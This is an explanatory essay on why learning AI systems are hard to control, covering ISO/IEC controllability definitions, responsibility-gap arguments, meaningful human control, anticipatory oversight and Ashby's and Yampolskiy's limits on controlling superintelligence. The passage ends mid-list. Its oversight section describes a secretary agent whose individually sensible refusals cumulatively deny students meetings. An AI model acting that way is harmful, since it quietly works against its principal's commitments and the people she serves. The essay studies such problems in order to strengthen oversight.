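# Controllability of complex learning systems: why control, transparency, legal responsibility and value alignment are hard to secure together

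## What it means to control a system that learns

A system is controllable if an outside controller can intervene in how it works. Engineers have long built controllability into heating systems, aircraft and power stations, whose designers can usually say beforehand what the machine can do. It is harder to build into artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn from data. Some have more possible behaviours than anyone could list, some change after release, some answer the same question differently on different days, and some take on tasks that nobody planned for. If people cannot control such systems, it may also be harder to explain them, decide who should be legally responsible for the harm they cause, and keep them working towards what people value.

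### Two conditions for control

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission define controllability in technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The system must be able to show its state to a controller well enough for the controller to act, and it must be able to accept and carry out the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. Either condition can fail while the other is met. For example, a driver whose steering column breaks can still see the road but can't steer.

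ISO/IEC define a controller as either an authorised human or another external agent. A monitoring program that shuts down a faulty model counts, so a system can be controllable in this sense while no person is watching it. Human oversight requires people who watch the system in use and have the power and understanding to correct or stop it. ISO/IEC call controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight.

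A control point is any part of a system's interface where a controller can apply a control, such as a function or a physical switch. A lender that scores loan applications with a machine-learning model, and retrains the model every week on new repayment records, might have three control points: a setting for the cut-off score below which it refuses a loan, a command that restores last week's model, and a switch that sends every application to a human underwriter. To stop using a bad model, the lender needs the command or the switch, because moving the cut-off would only change how many people the model turns away.

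A state is a stage of operation that shows in the system's internal parameters and observable characteristics. Designers choose the states, and ISO/IEC recommend that each one be meaningful to the business, last long enough to test, be visible to qualified people through logs or similar tools, and be reachable through defined operations. For the lender, the states might be "training", "awaiting approval", "live" and "withdrawn". Because a model's parameters vary continuously and the designer groups them into a few named states, the lender's model may be "live" in both March and April but score the same applicant differently.

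A safe state involves no unwanted consequences or loss of control and does not lead to either. Every other state is unsafe, and ISO/IEC counts uncertain states as unsafe too. An out-of-control state is an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or execute feasible instructions, perhaps because a connection has dropped or resources have run out. If the lender's command to restore last week's model hangs while the current model keeps approving loans, the system is out of control, even if the loans are good.

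### Working as specified and being safe

A system can be safe or unsafe whether or not it works as specified. ISO/IEC illustrate a safe failure with a credit system that blocks a loan because it has wrongly predicted the risk of default. That failure does not by itself put the system in an unsafe state. The example is persuasive from the lender's point of view, but an applicant who would have repaid has suffered an unwanted consequence, so whether the state was safe depends on whose wants are considered.

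Lending also provides the opposite case. A lender learns whether accepted applicants repay but never learns whether rejected ones would have. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, explain that testing a new model on accepted applicants overstates how well it will do on everyone who applies, because those applicants are the ones an earlier model rated least risky. The retrained model can pass its check every Monday and still misjudge the people it rejects. Weekly retraining may then perpetuate the error, because later models learn from the loans granted under this one.

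Kozodoi and colleagues could measure the problem because they had an unusual set of micro-loans that a lender had approved at random. Guessing how rejected applicants would have behaved and adding those guesses to the training data helped only modestly. Correcting the evaluation helped more, raising profit by about eight percent when the corrected figures were used to choose the acceptance rate. That figure measures the lender's gain and doesn't show how much better the applicants fared.

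Restoring an earlier version of a model does not undo the effects of decisions already made with the newer one. ISO/IEC note that changing a system's state can have irreversible side effects on its surroundings. For example, a family that was refused a loan because of a model's fault, and lost a house purchase as a result, will not get the house back when the lender finds the fault.

### Four properties that strain the conditions

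Complexity means having so many interacting parts and possible states that nobody can list or check them all. It mainly makes a system harder to observe. If the lender's model used only thirty yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there would be 2^30 possible combinations, or about 1.07 billion. A tester who tried a million a day would need nearly three years to check them all, and by then weekly retraining would have replaced the model about 150 times. ISO/IEC acknowledge this problem for deep learning, which trains networks made of many layers of simple computing units. Nobody can determine the whole range of such a model's outputs in advance, so "unidentified states can always exist". Since uncertain states count as unsafe, a designer cannot show that a deep-learning system has no unsafe states by checking each one.

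Complexity weakens the instruction condition less. Operators can switch a model off whether or not anyone understands it, but complexity makes it harder to instruct the model in a way that corrects one fault and leaves everything else unchanged.

Autonomous learning is a change in a system's behaviour that comes from data or experience, without a person writing the new rule. It is close to "continuous learning", which the ISO/IEC vocabulary standard *Information technology* (2022) defines as incremental training while the system is in operation. In the same standard, "autonomy" applies only to a system that can modify its own domain of use or its goal without outside control. The lender's model learns but is not autonomous in this sense, because it only scores loans.

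Learning makes observations go out of date. What the lender found out about this week's model applies to next week's only as far as the two are similar. Learning can also undo instructions. If an analyst corrects a weight inside the model by hand, the next round of training may reverse the correction, whereas a cap on loan size set outside the model stays in place. Lenders have reason to retrain because borrowers and economies change, but they can retrain without identifying what changed. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) addresses that missing step by offering a way to audit what type of shift the evidence supports, and it leaves retraining policy aside.

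A US case shows how advance review can conflict with the pace of model changes. In 2020 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave the lender Upstart a "no-action letter", a form of special regulatory treatment, which required Upstart to notify the bureau before making significant changes to its AI model. In April 2022 Upstart notified the bureau that it would add a large number of new variables. The bureau wanted time to evaluate them, but Upstart asked to end the arrangement so that it could make the changes promptly in response to the market, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no action letter* (2022). The bureau terminated the letter. Upstart itself proposed the variables, so this was not autonomous learning, but reviewing a system that learns autonomously poses the same kind of difficulty, and a weekly cycle would make it worse.

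A system is non-deterministic if it can give different outputs for the same input under apparently the same conditions. This is easily confused with error. The ISO/IEC vocabulary describes AI based on statistical approaches as producing outputs with a given probability of error, but a statistical model can make the same error about an applicant every time. The lender would see non-determinism if two training runs on the same records, with different random starting points, produced models that disagreed about the same person. Both conditions then hold only with some probability. One observation is no longer enough to establish how the system behaves, and an instruction that worked in the test may not work in use. If a control has a 1 percent chance of failing in each run, independently of the others, the probability that a hundred tests all miss the fault is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent.

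Open-ended development is growth in a system's tasks, tools or skills beyond the range that its makers fixed and tested at release. A model that only scores loans shows little of it. But suppose the lender builds the model into an assistant that can also write to applicants, and the assistant begins negotiating repayment terms. The cut-off setting does not govern what it writes. Open-ended development most directly weakens the instruction condition, because designers place control points around the tasks they foresee. It also weakens observation. ISO/IEC ask designers to identify the acceptable target states during design and development, but in this example nobody had identified negotiation as a state at that stage.

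### Control over the system and control over outcomes

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. It must not be a foregone conclusion, so wanting the sun to rise doesn't give anyone control over the sunrise. Winning a lottery without cheating doesn't count as control either, because nobody can do it reliably.

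They give four requirements:

- Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and to re-set them when they fail or stop being worth pursuing.
- There must be a working control loop, which senses the surroundings, decides, intervenes and then senses again.
- The system that pursues the goal needs "requisite variety", meaning enough capacity to counter the disturbances it will meet.
- The goals of any subsystems must be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole.

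The lender can fall short on any of these requirements. Its sensing is faulty if it sees repayments only from people it accepted. Its variety is too small if a recession brings kinds of default that no setting of the model can handle. The requirements can also conflict, since enforcing alignment usually narrows what a subsystem can do. For example, if the lender bars the model from using postcodes to comply with a fairness policy, the model loses one way to spot a local fraud ring.

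Chin and colleagues write control as a function f(g, s), which takes a goal g and a system s and returns yes or no. The answer for the same system can therefore differ from one goal to another. For the credit model, it may be yes for profitable lending and no for fair access to credit. It also matters who sets the goal, because the lender, the regulator and the applicant want different things from the model.

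Chin and colleagues argue that much writing on AI blurs the difference between losing control of an AI system and losing control of the things people care about, and assumes that one leads to the other without explaining how. Either can happen without the other. The lender might see every state of the credit model and have every instruction carried out, yet still drift away from its aim of lending fairly. Or the model might be opaque and hard to correct, yet the lender could still meet its aims by capping the size of loans, approving a few at random to see who repays, and letting people appeal. In one of Chin and colleagues' examples, a delivery company gets its parcels delivered without deciding how each driver steers.

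The account is conceptual, and its examples illustrate the framework but do not test it. What counts as "plausible" or "reliable" depends on the context and on the people who set the goal, so two observers can agree on every fact about the lender and still disagree about whether it is in control. Control in this sense also does not require good goals, so a lender that sets out to exploit desperate people and reliably does so is in control.

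### Four aims and a chain of claims

For that last reason, control is only one of four aims. Control in the narrower sense requires a controllable system and a controller who uses the control points. Transparency means that correct and usable information is available about what a system does and why. It depends in part on observability, the extent to which a system's relevant state can be known from outside. Observability is not enough, however, because the lender's engineers may have full logs while a refused applicant has been given no reason she can understand or contest.

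Legal responsibility determines who must answer for harm. One form is liability, a legal duty to compensate, which may or may not require fault. Value alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what the relevant people want or ought to want. This is a broader condition than Chin and colleagues' fourth requirement, which concerns only whether the goals of a part match the goals of the whole. A model could meet that requirement by fitting the lender's goals perfectly, even if those goals were themselves the problem.

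The claim about complex learning systems links these aims through control. Complexity, autonomous learning, non-determinism and open-ended development weaken human control. Weaker control leaves a responsibility gap, where somebody should answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions of responsibility. Without control, no scheme of assurance can work either. Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a stated claim about a system, such as that it is safe enough for a given use.

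Any step in the argument could fail while the others hold. Engineers might control a model they cannot read by placing limits around it. A legislature might make the lender pay for wrongful refusals, however little the lender could foresee or influence them. An assessor with little access to the model might find good grounds for confidence from its record of outcomes. "Control" also has to mean the same thing throughout the argument. If the four properties only prevent people from seeing the model's inner states, and assurance fails only when people lose control over outcomes, then the argument needs another step to connect the two.

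## The argument that learning machines leave nobody responsible

The claim that weaker control leaves nobody responsible comes from Andreas Matthias. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), he argued that machines that learn while they work will cause harms that nobody can justly be held responsible for. He mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, although a court can sometimes order a company to pay without finding that anyone did wrong.

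### Matthias's argument

Matthias begins with machines that do not learn. The operator learns from a manual how the machine will respond to what she does. She can then use it as she decides, and by switching it on she accepts responsibility for the results. The manual thus transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. If the machine departs from the manual, she never had control of that behaviour, so the manufacturer is responsible for it. Shared expectations can take the place of a written manual. Someone who lights a candle properly and burns down his house is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

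Even with ordinary machines, nobody is responsible for some accidents. Matthias imagines a NASA technician remotely steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss.

The argument about learning machines has five steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over her behaviour and its consequences.
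2. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives in the light of them. For someone who makes or runs a machine, this includes being able to predict what it will do.
3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a given situation.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control over the machine's actions to be justly responsible for them.
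5. Nobody else has that control either, so nobody is responsible.

One of his examples is an elevator system that learns. A ninety-floor tower has sixteen elevators, and the software that directs them tries to keep waiting times short. During a week-long conference on floor 34, the software should learn to leave idle elevators there, and it should stop when the conference ends. It learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors to improve. Suppose it leaves an executive waiting on floor 34 for half an hour. He misses a meeting, and the delay causes a large financial loss.

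The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own settings since the sale. It might even be possible to prove that the average wait will eventually reach its minimum, but such a proof would not predict what happens to one man on one afternoon. The building's owner can't predict the elevator's behavior either. A manual could explain how the elevator learns without telling her what it will do on a given day, so the manufacturer does not have that kind of control to give her.

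Matthias describes the loss of control as gradual. A programmer who writes every line can find and correct each mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned in a mass of numerical weights, so its designer can only infer the content by testing it. If the network also keeps learning in use, the test results go out of date. The argument therefore depends mainly on autonomous learning and hardly on non-determinism. A learning elevator that always responded the same way to the same history would raise the same problem, because nobody could foresee the history.

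### Is releasing the machine a controlled act?

The argument's weakest step is the inference that people can't control a machine if they can't predict what it will do. Chin and colleagues' delivery company controls where its parcels end up without knowing how each driver will steer. Similarly, an elevator manufacturer could add a fixed rule, outside the learned part of the software, that sends the next free elevator to any call older than three minutes. Nobody could predict where the elevators would be at noon, but the executive would be very unlikely to wait half an hour.

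Matthias argues that simple, fixed programs cannot handle tasks like this one. That may be true of directing the elevators, but designers could still set a fixed limit on what a learning program may do. To set it, they must think of the bad outcome in advance. A half-hour wait is easy to foresee. In another of Matthias's examples, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child. A speed limit would have helped, but only if the designers had considered that the robot might change how it walks.

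Even where nobody could have prevented the particular harm, somebody decided to put the machine into service. Matthias recognises this in a footnote, where he writes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators if the manual does not properly advertise the dangers. He calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. He also argues that statistical knowledge does not help to settle who is responsible, because even if 97 percent of elevators run within 1 percent of their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors.

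Statistics do help in judging the decision to sell. Suppose that tests show one half-hour wait in every 100,000 rides, and that the tower has 20,000 rides a day. The manufacturer cannot know who will be stranded, but it can expect one such person every five days. It knows what kind of harm to expect and how often, and it could choose not to sell. Hiding the figure is within the manufacturer's control, and the manufacturer is to blame if it does so. If it puts the figure in the manual and the owner buys anyway, the manual has transferred control over the risk to the owner, much as an ordinary manual transfers control over a behaviour.

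This leaves a smaller set of cases, in which everyone tested the machine properly, disclosed the risks and had good reason to use it, and it still hurt someone. Matthias's lung cancer example is close to such a case. A program reads biopsy images in places without a senior pathologist, and its designers have made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. A healthy patient who receives a frightening diagnosis is harmed. The designers chose this trade-off deliberately, so they should be able to defend it, but it's hard to see what they did wrong.

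In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) uses a thought experiment to ask how much responsibility comes from starting a machine. A car factory runs without people once an operator presses a button. Calderonio considers the operator responsible for a car made in a normal run, since nothing would have happened without the operator. In another run, a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car instead of stopping. Calderonio thinks it may be too much to hold the operator fully responsible for harm from the altered car. He also denies that the robots decided anything, because they only carried out a program that made them adaptable from the start.

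The example shows that a person can start a process without controlling it. The operator caused everything that followed, including things he could not foresee or stop. A better candidate for responsibility is whoever installed robots that improvise when a part is missing, rather than robots that halt. That person had a real choice and could have known what kind of trouble it might bring.

### One gap, several or none

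According to Matthias, calling a person responsible can mean either that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that she is a proper target of reactions such as resentment and gratitude. An argument that works for one meaning may fail for the other, since someone can owe an explanation without deserving resentment.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) extends this by separating four gaps. Culpability concerns who deserves blame. Moral accountability concerns people's ability to explain their conduct to those it affects, and public accountability concerns the explanations that officials owe to citizens. Active responsibility concerns the duty to prevent harm. If the elevator were in a city hall, there might be nobody to blame for the long wait, but the city would still owe its visitors an explanation and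 the manufacturer would still have a duty to prevent another long wait.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject "fatalism", which treats the gap as new and intractable, and "deflationism", which treats it as a false problem. They also reject "solutionism", the belief that a new technical or legal tool will be enough. A compensation fund, for example, could pay the executive without anyone having to explain why the elevator did not come.

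Some philosophers, including Peter Königs and Daniel Tigard, doubt that there is much of a problem. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) describe Königs as a deflationist who holds that existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. Tigard's 2021 paper is titled *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. According to Tibebu and Shemtaga, he offers a forward-looking alternative, corrective responsibility, which focuses on putting things right.

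Matthias's example of the Mars vehicle gives the deflationists some support. Nobody is responsible for the loss, society pays for it, and he sees no injustice in that. The five steps therefore establish a troubling gap only with a further premise, that somebody ought to answer for the harms that learning machines cause. Matthias relies on the growing number of such harms. The number matters, since people who accept an occasional blameless accident may object to a technology that causes them daily. But they might then be objecting mainly to the amount of harm, rather than to the fact that nobody is responsible for it.

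Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, takes the opposite side from Königs, as the title indicates. Much of the disagreement is about how important blame and resentment are. *Responsibility gaps and technology* calls this one of the key questions still in dispute, and attributes the problem to how people think about responsibility rather than to advanced technology. If having no proper target for their resentment is a serious loss to victims, compensation and repair do not fully address a blameless harm, but they leave very little undone if resentment is only a feeling that victims could do without.

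Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp focus on risk instead of blame, and argue that the real problem is a control gap, which exists when a machine's level of risk is higher than is morally acceptable. Baum, Kiener and colleagues adopt this description of the task in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026). Describing the problem this way makes the elevator easier to judge, because an engineer can measure the rate of long waits and compare it with a standard. But Matthias's argument can still apply, because a machine can meet the standard and still hurt somebody. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp has since proposed replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

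Nyholm and Lang argue that opaque AI in healthcare does create responsibility gaps, but that the people involved should voluntarily take on some moral responsibility for things they are not strictly to blame for. They think this would make using such systems permissible. Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, has defended the related idea that a person can make herself answerable for what an AI system does by declaring that she is.

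This rejects Matthias's first premise, because it lets a person become responsible by making a commitment, even without control. Promises already work somewhat like this, since a person can guarantee a friend's debt without controlling whether the friend pays. But people may not volunteer, or the wrong people may. A hospital could press a junior doctor to take responsibility for a diagnostic system that she neither chose nor understands, while the system's maker does not come forward.

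### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's own answer is to design for meaningful human control, an idea that began in debates about autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for it. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues try to turn these conditions into guidance for engineers.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, which tracks temperature because its mercury moves when the temperature changes and stays still when only the humidity changes. Someone who changes jobs only for a higher salary is likewise tracking money. Matthias's elevators track the average wait. If they behave no differently when one person has been waiting for twenty-five minutes, they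 are not tracking the reason that nobody should be left stranded.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a proper technical and moral understanding of its behaviour, capabilities and possible effects. Someone who supervises an automated car without knowing the traffic rules would not qualify. This condition is easier to meet than Matthias's demand for prediction, because an engineer can know that the elevators sometimes strand people, roughly how often, and why this matters, without knowing when it will next happen.

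Tracking is a stricter requirement than Matthias's idea of control. A perfectly predictable elevator that always skipped the floor with the medical clinic would satisfy Matthias but fail to track an important reason. Tracking therefore makes value alignment part of the definition of control. For Chin and colleagues, by contrast, a lender that reliably achieves an exploitative goal is fully in control.

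Critics have called meaningful human control ill-defined and of little use to designers. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues respond with four properties a system should have. Its makers should define the morally significant situations in which it ought to operate. The people and the AI should have compatible representations of what is going on. A person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. The AI's actions should be explicitly linked to the actions of people who know they are morally responsible.

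One of their two test cases is a car that can normally complete a whole trip by itself, but its driver must watch it constantly and take over when it signals. The manufacturer advertises its autonomy, and the car doesn't check whether the driver is paying attention. If responsibility should match ability, it would be unfair to place all of it on a driver who has had nothing to do for an hour. The properties don't provide a way to choose between people whose reasons conflict, such as a passenger in a hurry and a pedestrian who wants cars to go slowly.

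Baum and colleagues discuss a related problem raised by Veluwenkamp. Suppose the system should track reasons that count in favour of an action whatever its user wants. Some of those reasons may apply equally to everyone. If the car slows down because injuries are bad, that reason does not identify any particular person, so it does not show who is responsible for the car.

### Anticipatory oversight and strict answerability

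In September 2026, Baum and colleagues proposed a way to apply these ideas to agentic AI, systems that carry out long series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. Their example is a secretary agent for the head of a research group. It sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, and schedules or declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If she had to approve every action, she would lose the time the agent was meant to save. Matthias made the same point about the lung cancer program, which would have no purpose if an expert had to check every result.

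Checking only overall patterns is too coarse, but a problem can also go unnoticed when each action is reviewed separately. Suppose that over a week the agent declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason such as a slot already taken. Students tend to ask at short notice, so the refusals fall mostly on them. The group leader is committed to mentoring her students and would object to this pattern, even though she might have approved each refusal on its own.

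Baum and colleagues call her commitment to mentoring a distal reason, which is broader and further removed from any single action than a proximal reason such as avoiding a clash at three o'clock. A self-driving car can likewise respond to every proximal reason to brake or give way and still neglect a distal one, such as its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Anticipatory oversight means putting the distal reasons in place before the agent acts.

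The group leader does this by writing what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. It sets out the agent's purposes, what the agent may and may not do, what it should weigh, and when it must hand a matter back to her. She cannot think of everything beforehand, so she later reads the records of what the agent did, notices that student meetings are missing, and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues' answer to Veluwenkamp is that many of the reasons in the agenda come from her roles as supervisor, colleague and employee. The reason to see students belongs to her because she is their supervisor, even if everyone has some reason to care about education.

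The proposal also changes what responsibility requires. Under strict moral answerability, the group leader owes an explanation and a justification to the people the agent harms, whether or not she was at fault. She may show that the conduct was right, or admit that it was wrong but offer an excuse. If she can do neither, she becomes open to blame. A student who lost a supervision meeting is entitled to demand an answer, and so is a colleague whose confidential manuscript the agent forwarded.

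David Shoemaker, a philosopher of responsibility, has objected to this kind of view. He argues that a person is answerable only if she had the opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against her conduct, and that she has no such opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that the group leader had an earlier opportunity. She could take precautions against leaks in general, even if she could not foresee this one, and taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against leaks.

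Kiener's reply is persuasive for kinds of harm that somebody can name, but weaker for open-ended development. If the agent acquires a new tool and causes a kind of harm that nobody had reason to consider, the group leader had no earlier opportunity to guard against it either. Baum and colleagues limit her answerability to harms that her role required her to guard against, so other harms may still leave a gap, at least in her responsibility.

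Baum and colleagues insist that the group leader owes the student an answer even if she cannot reconstruct how the agent weighed its options. Her honest answer may then be "I don't know why it did that", followed by an apology. To make better answers possible, Baum and colleagues require records that a person can read and compare with the agenda. They conclude that people should postpone high-risk uses if current systems cannot provide such records. Strict answerability can give someone the duty to explain what an opaque system did, but that person cannot fulfil the duty very well without transparency.

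If the agenda was sound but the software failed to follow it, the provider must answer for the failure. Baum and colleagues hold that the provider and the group leader can each be fully answerable for the same harm, but they leave open who should pay compensation. They acknowledge that agendas and inspection records could become a ritual that creates only the appearance of control, and they exclude cases in which several AI agents or several principals interact.

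### The Accountability Incompleteness Theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga try to prove that responsibility gaps become unavoidable when people and AI agents influence one another closely enough. They represent responsibility for a type of outcome as shares between 0 and 1, which both people and machines can hold. Four axioms limit how anyone may assign the shares:

- **Attributability:** an agent can have a share only if its action had a causal effect on the outcome.
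- **Foreseeability Bound:** an agent's share cannot be greater than the probability of the outcome, given what the agent did and what it knew.
- **Non-Vacuity:** for every type of outcome, at least one agent's share must reach a fixed minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares must add up to exactly 1.

The theorem also assumes three things about the agents. First, each AI agent acts partly as a human supervisor would and partly on its own policy. Second, an agent can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if it has some causal effect on that outcome. Third, feedback between agents dies down, so their behaviour settles into a single stable pattern.

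Two numbers measure how independent an AI agent is. Executive autonomy is the probability that it acts in a way its supervisor would not approve. Epistemic autonomy is the proportion of the information in its beliefs that cannot be inferred from the supervisor's beliefs. Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply the two to get the agent's compound autonomy, and write Λ for the lowest compound autonomy among the AI agents that take part in feedback cycles with people.

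In such a cycle, each member's output influences the next member, and the last member's output influences the first. |C_min| is the number of agents in the smallest cycle that contains at least one human and one artificial agent. If a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, the treatment model advises a physician, and the physician sends updates to the diagnostic model, the cycle has three members.

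The proof concerns outcomes that only the members of the cycle can affect, so under Attributability everyone else has a share of zero. According to a lemma, no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, because part of what happens depends on an AI agent's private beliefs. The Foreseeability Bound limits each member's share to that probability, so the shares add up to at most |C_min| × (1 − Λ). Completeness requires them to add up to 1, which is impossible when Λ is greater than 1 − 1/|C_min|, a threshold that Tibebu and Shemtaga call the Accountability Horizon.

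The secretary agent can illustrate this with invented numbers. If it adapts to the group leader's responses and she adapts to what it does, they form a cycle of two, and the threshold is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. Let its executive autonomy be 0.8 and its epistemic autonomy 0.7, so that its compound autonomy is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is above the threshold. Each of the two can then have at most 0.44 of the responsibility. Together they have at most 0.88, so at least 0.12 belongs to nobody.

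Better transparency could change the result. If a tool helped the group leader follow the agent's beliefs, and epistemic autonomy fell to 0.6, compound autonomy would be 0.48 and the conflict would disappear. Tibebu and Shemtaga count this as a reduction in autonomy. They maintain that audits and explanations cannot help while autonomy stays above the threshold.

The result also depends on whether influence runs in a cycle. If officials review an AI system's drafts and the system does not adapt to their responses, there is no cycle and the theorem does not apply, however autonomous the system is. Tibebu and Shemtaga therefore suggest preventing AI agents from adapting to their reviewers within the same round of decisions. Baum and colleagues want the agent to adjust its behaviour promptly when the group leader corrects it, which may create the kind of cycle that Tibebu and Shemtaga want to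 avoid. Revising the agenda between rounds would satisfy both proposals.

*The Accountability Horizon*, a preprint, tests its model on 3,000 randomly generated synthetic cases. In every case with a cycle, the unassigned share of responsibility was positive exactly when autonomy exceeded the threshold. This result was guaranteed because both quantities come from the same formula. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the tests check only the model's internal consistency and do not show that it fits real systems. In their invented hospital example, autonomy (Λ) is 0.175, against a threshold of about 0.667. A trading example comes closer, at 0.621, and making its agents somewhat more autonomous leaves a tenth of the responsibility unassigned.

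The lemma is a more serious problem than the lack of real data. It moves from a limit on how much information an agent has about an outcome to a limit on how probable the agent can consider that outcome, which is a different thing. Suppose the secretary agent turns away at least one student in 95 weeks out of 100. From this record, the group leader can put the probability of it happening in a given week at about 0.95 without any insight into the agent's beliefs, although the lemma allows her at most 0.44. A bound in the appendix includes the outcome's ordinary probability, but the main lemma leaves it out, so the proof as it stands does not establish the threshold for outcomes that are likely anyway.

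Unlikely outcomes are a problem for the Foreseeability Bound. If someone loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger, the chance of killing him is one in six. Under this axiom, the shooter can have at most a sixth of the responsibility for the death, so Completeness fails even though no AI is involved. Most people would hold the shooter fully responsible because he knew the risk, which suggests that foreseeing a harm means knowing that it might happen, even if it probably won't.

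Another difficulty is that the machine's share counts towards the total. When the secretary agent's compound autonomy is 0.48, the group leader can hold at most 0.52 of the responsibility, and the agent must hold the other 0.48. The axioms allow this, but no person answers for the agent's share. If only people could hold shares, a cycle with one person would have a gap at any compound autonomy above zero.

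Even if the proof were repaired, someone with a different view of responsibility could reject its axioms. Strict responsibility, for example, does not include the Foreseeability Bound. Under strict responsibility, the group leader described by Baum and colleagues is fully answerable for a leak she had almost no chance of predicting, because she could have taken precautions against leaks. Attributability can still hold, since she set the agent to work.

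Joint responsibility violates Completeness as Tibebu and Shemtaga state it. If the group leader and the provider are each fully responsible, their shares add up to 2. Full responsibility also violates the Foreseeability Bound whenever either of them could not have been sure of the harm. Baum and colleagues defend such totals by saying that responsibility is "not a pie", so one person's share need not shrink because another person is also responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga point to courts that hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of an indivisible harm, and they suggest assigning responsibility to groups when individual shares are not enough. Matthias's response to the Mars accident also violates Completeness, but by leaving all of the responsibility unassigned and having society pay for the vehicle.

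## What mathematical proofs show about control

Unlike the Accountability Incompleteness Theorem, which concerns how people divide up responsibility, older theorems concern control itself. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, set out one of them, the law of requisite variety, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on how machines and living things regulate themselves. The law compares the number of things that can disturb a system with the number of ways a controller can respond.

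### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Suppose a cooling system has to keep a room at exactly 20 degrees, and ten kinds of weather would warm the room to 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 degrees above that target. Each setting of the cooler takes off a fixed number of degrees, so each kind of weather needs a different setting. The cooler can cancel all ten kinds of weather if it has ten settings, but only three kinds if it has three.

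Three settings can still limit the spread. If they lower the temperature by 2, 5 and 8 degrees, the room can always be kept at 19, 20, 21 or 22 degrees. No choice of three settings can leave fewer than four possible temperatures. With ten kinds of weather and only three settings, at least four kinds must share a setting, and each of those leaves the room at a different temperature.

Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general rule as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) is the variety of the controller's responses, and V(E) is the variety of the outcomes that remain. Variety is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, so subtracting varieties means dividing those numbers. With ten kinds of weather and three settings, the result is 3.33, so the room will have at least four different temperatures. K stands for buffering,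 which weakens disturbances before the controller has to respond. If thick walls halved the number of disturbances that reached the room, the minimum would fall from four temperatures to two.

The law rules out a single fixed outcome, but people often accept a range. If they are comfortable anywhere between 18 and 22 degrees, three settings are enough. Whether the cooler is in control therefore depends on the goal, as in Chin and colleagues' account.

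*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists the law as proven for perfect information and infinite speed. These assumptions favour the controller, since real controllers have neither. Chin and colleagues count how often a controller can intervene as part of its variety. By that measure, a group leader who reads her secretary agent's records once a week has little variety, however many different instructions she could give it.

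Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes another limit that Ashby found, for controllers that respond only to their own errors, as a thermostat does. The better such a controller works, the smaller its errors are and the less information it receives about the disturbances it has to correct. If it worked perfectly, it would receive no information at all, so it cannot work perfectly, though it can still work well enough to keep a house comfortable.

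Roger Conant and Ashby later proved that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy uses this theorem to argue that people could not control a superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than any human, because they could not model it. But Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the theorem concerns only the best possible regulator. A regulator can be good enough without being the best, as when a fence keeps a dog in a garden even though the owner cannot predict what the dog will do.

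Brcic and Yampolskiy also state that nobody can control a system's inner state without being able to observe it. They infer this from the mathematical duality of controllability and observability, but duality only means that a system is controllable exactly when a related system is observable. The same system can have one property without the other. For example, the lender's command to restore last week's model works even if nobody can read the current one.

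### Four kinds of control and an order to disobey

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, wants to prove that people cannot both completely control a superintelligence and be completely safe from it. He considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves easier ones for later work. He accepts that a tic-tac-toe program, which does not learn, is "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe".

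He distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond when its passenger tells it to stop:

- Under **explicit** control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under **implicit** control, it uses common sense and stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder.
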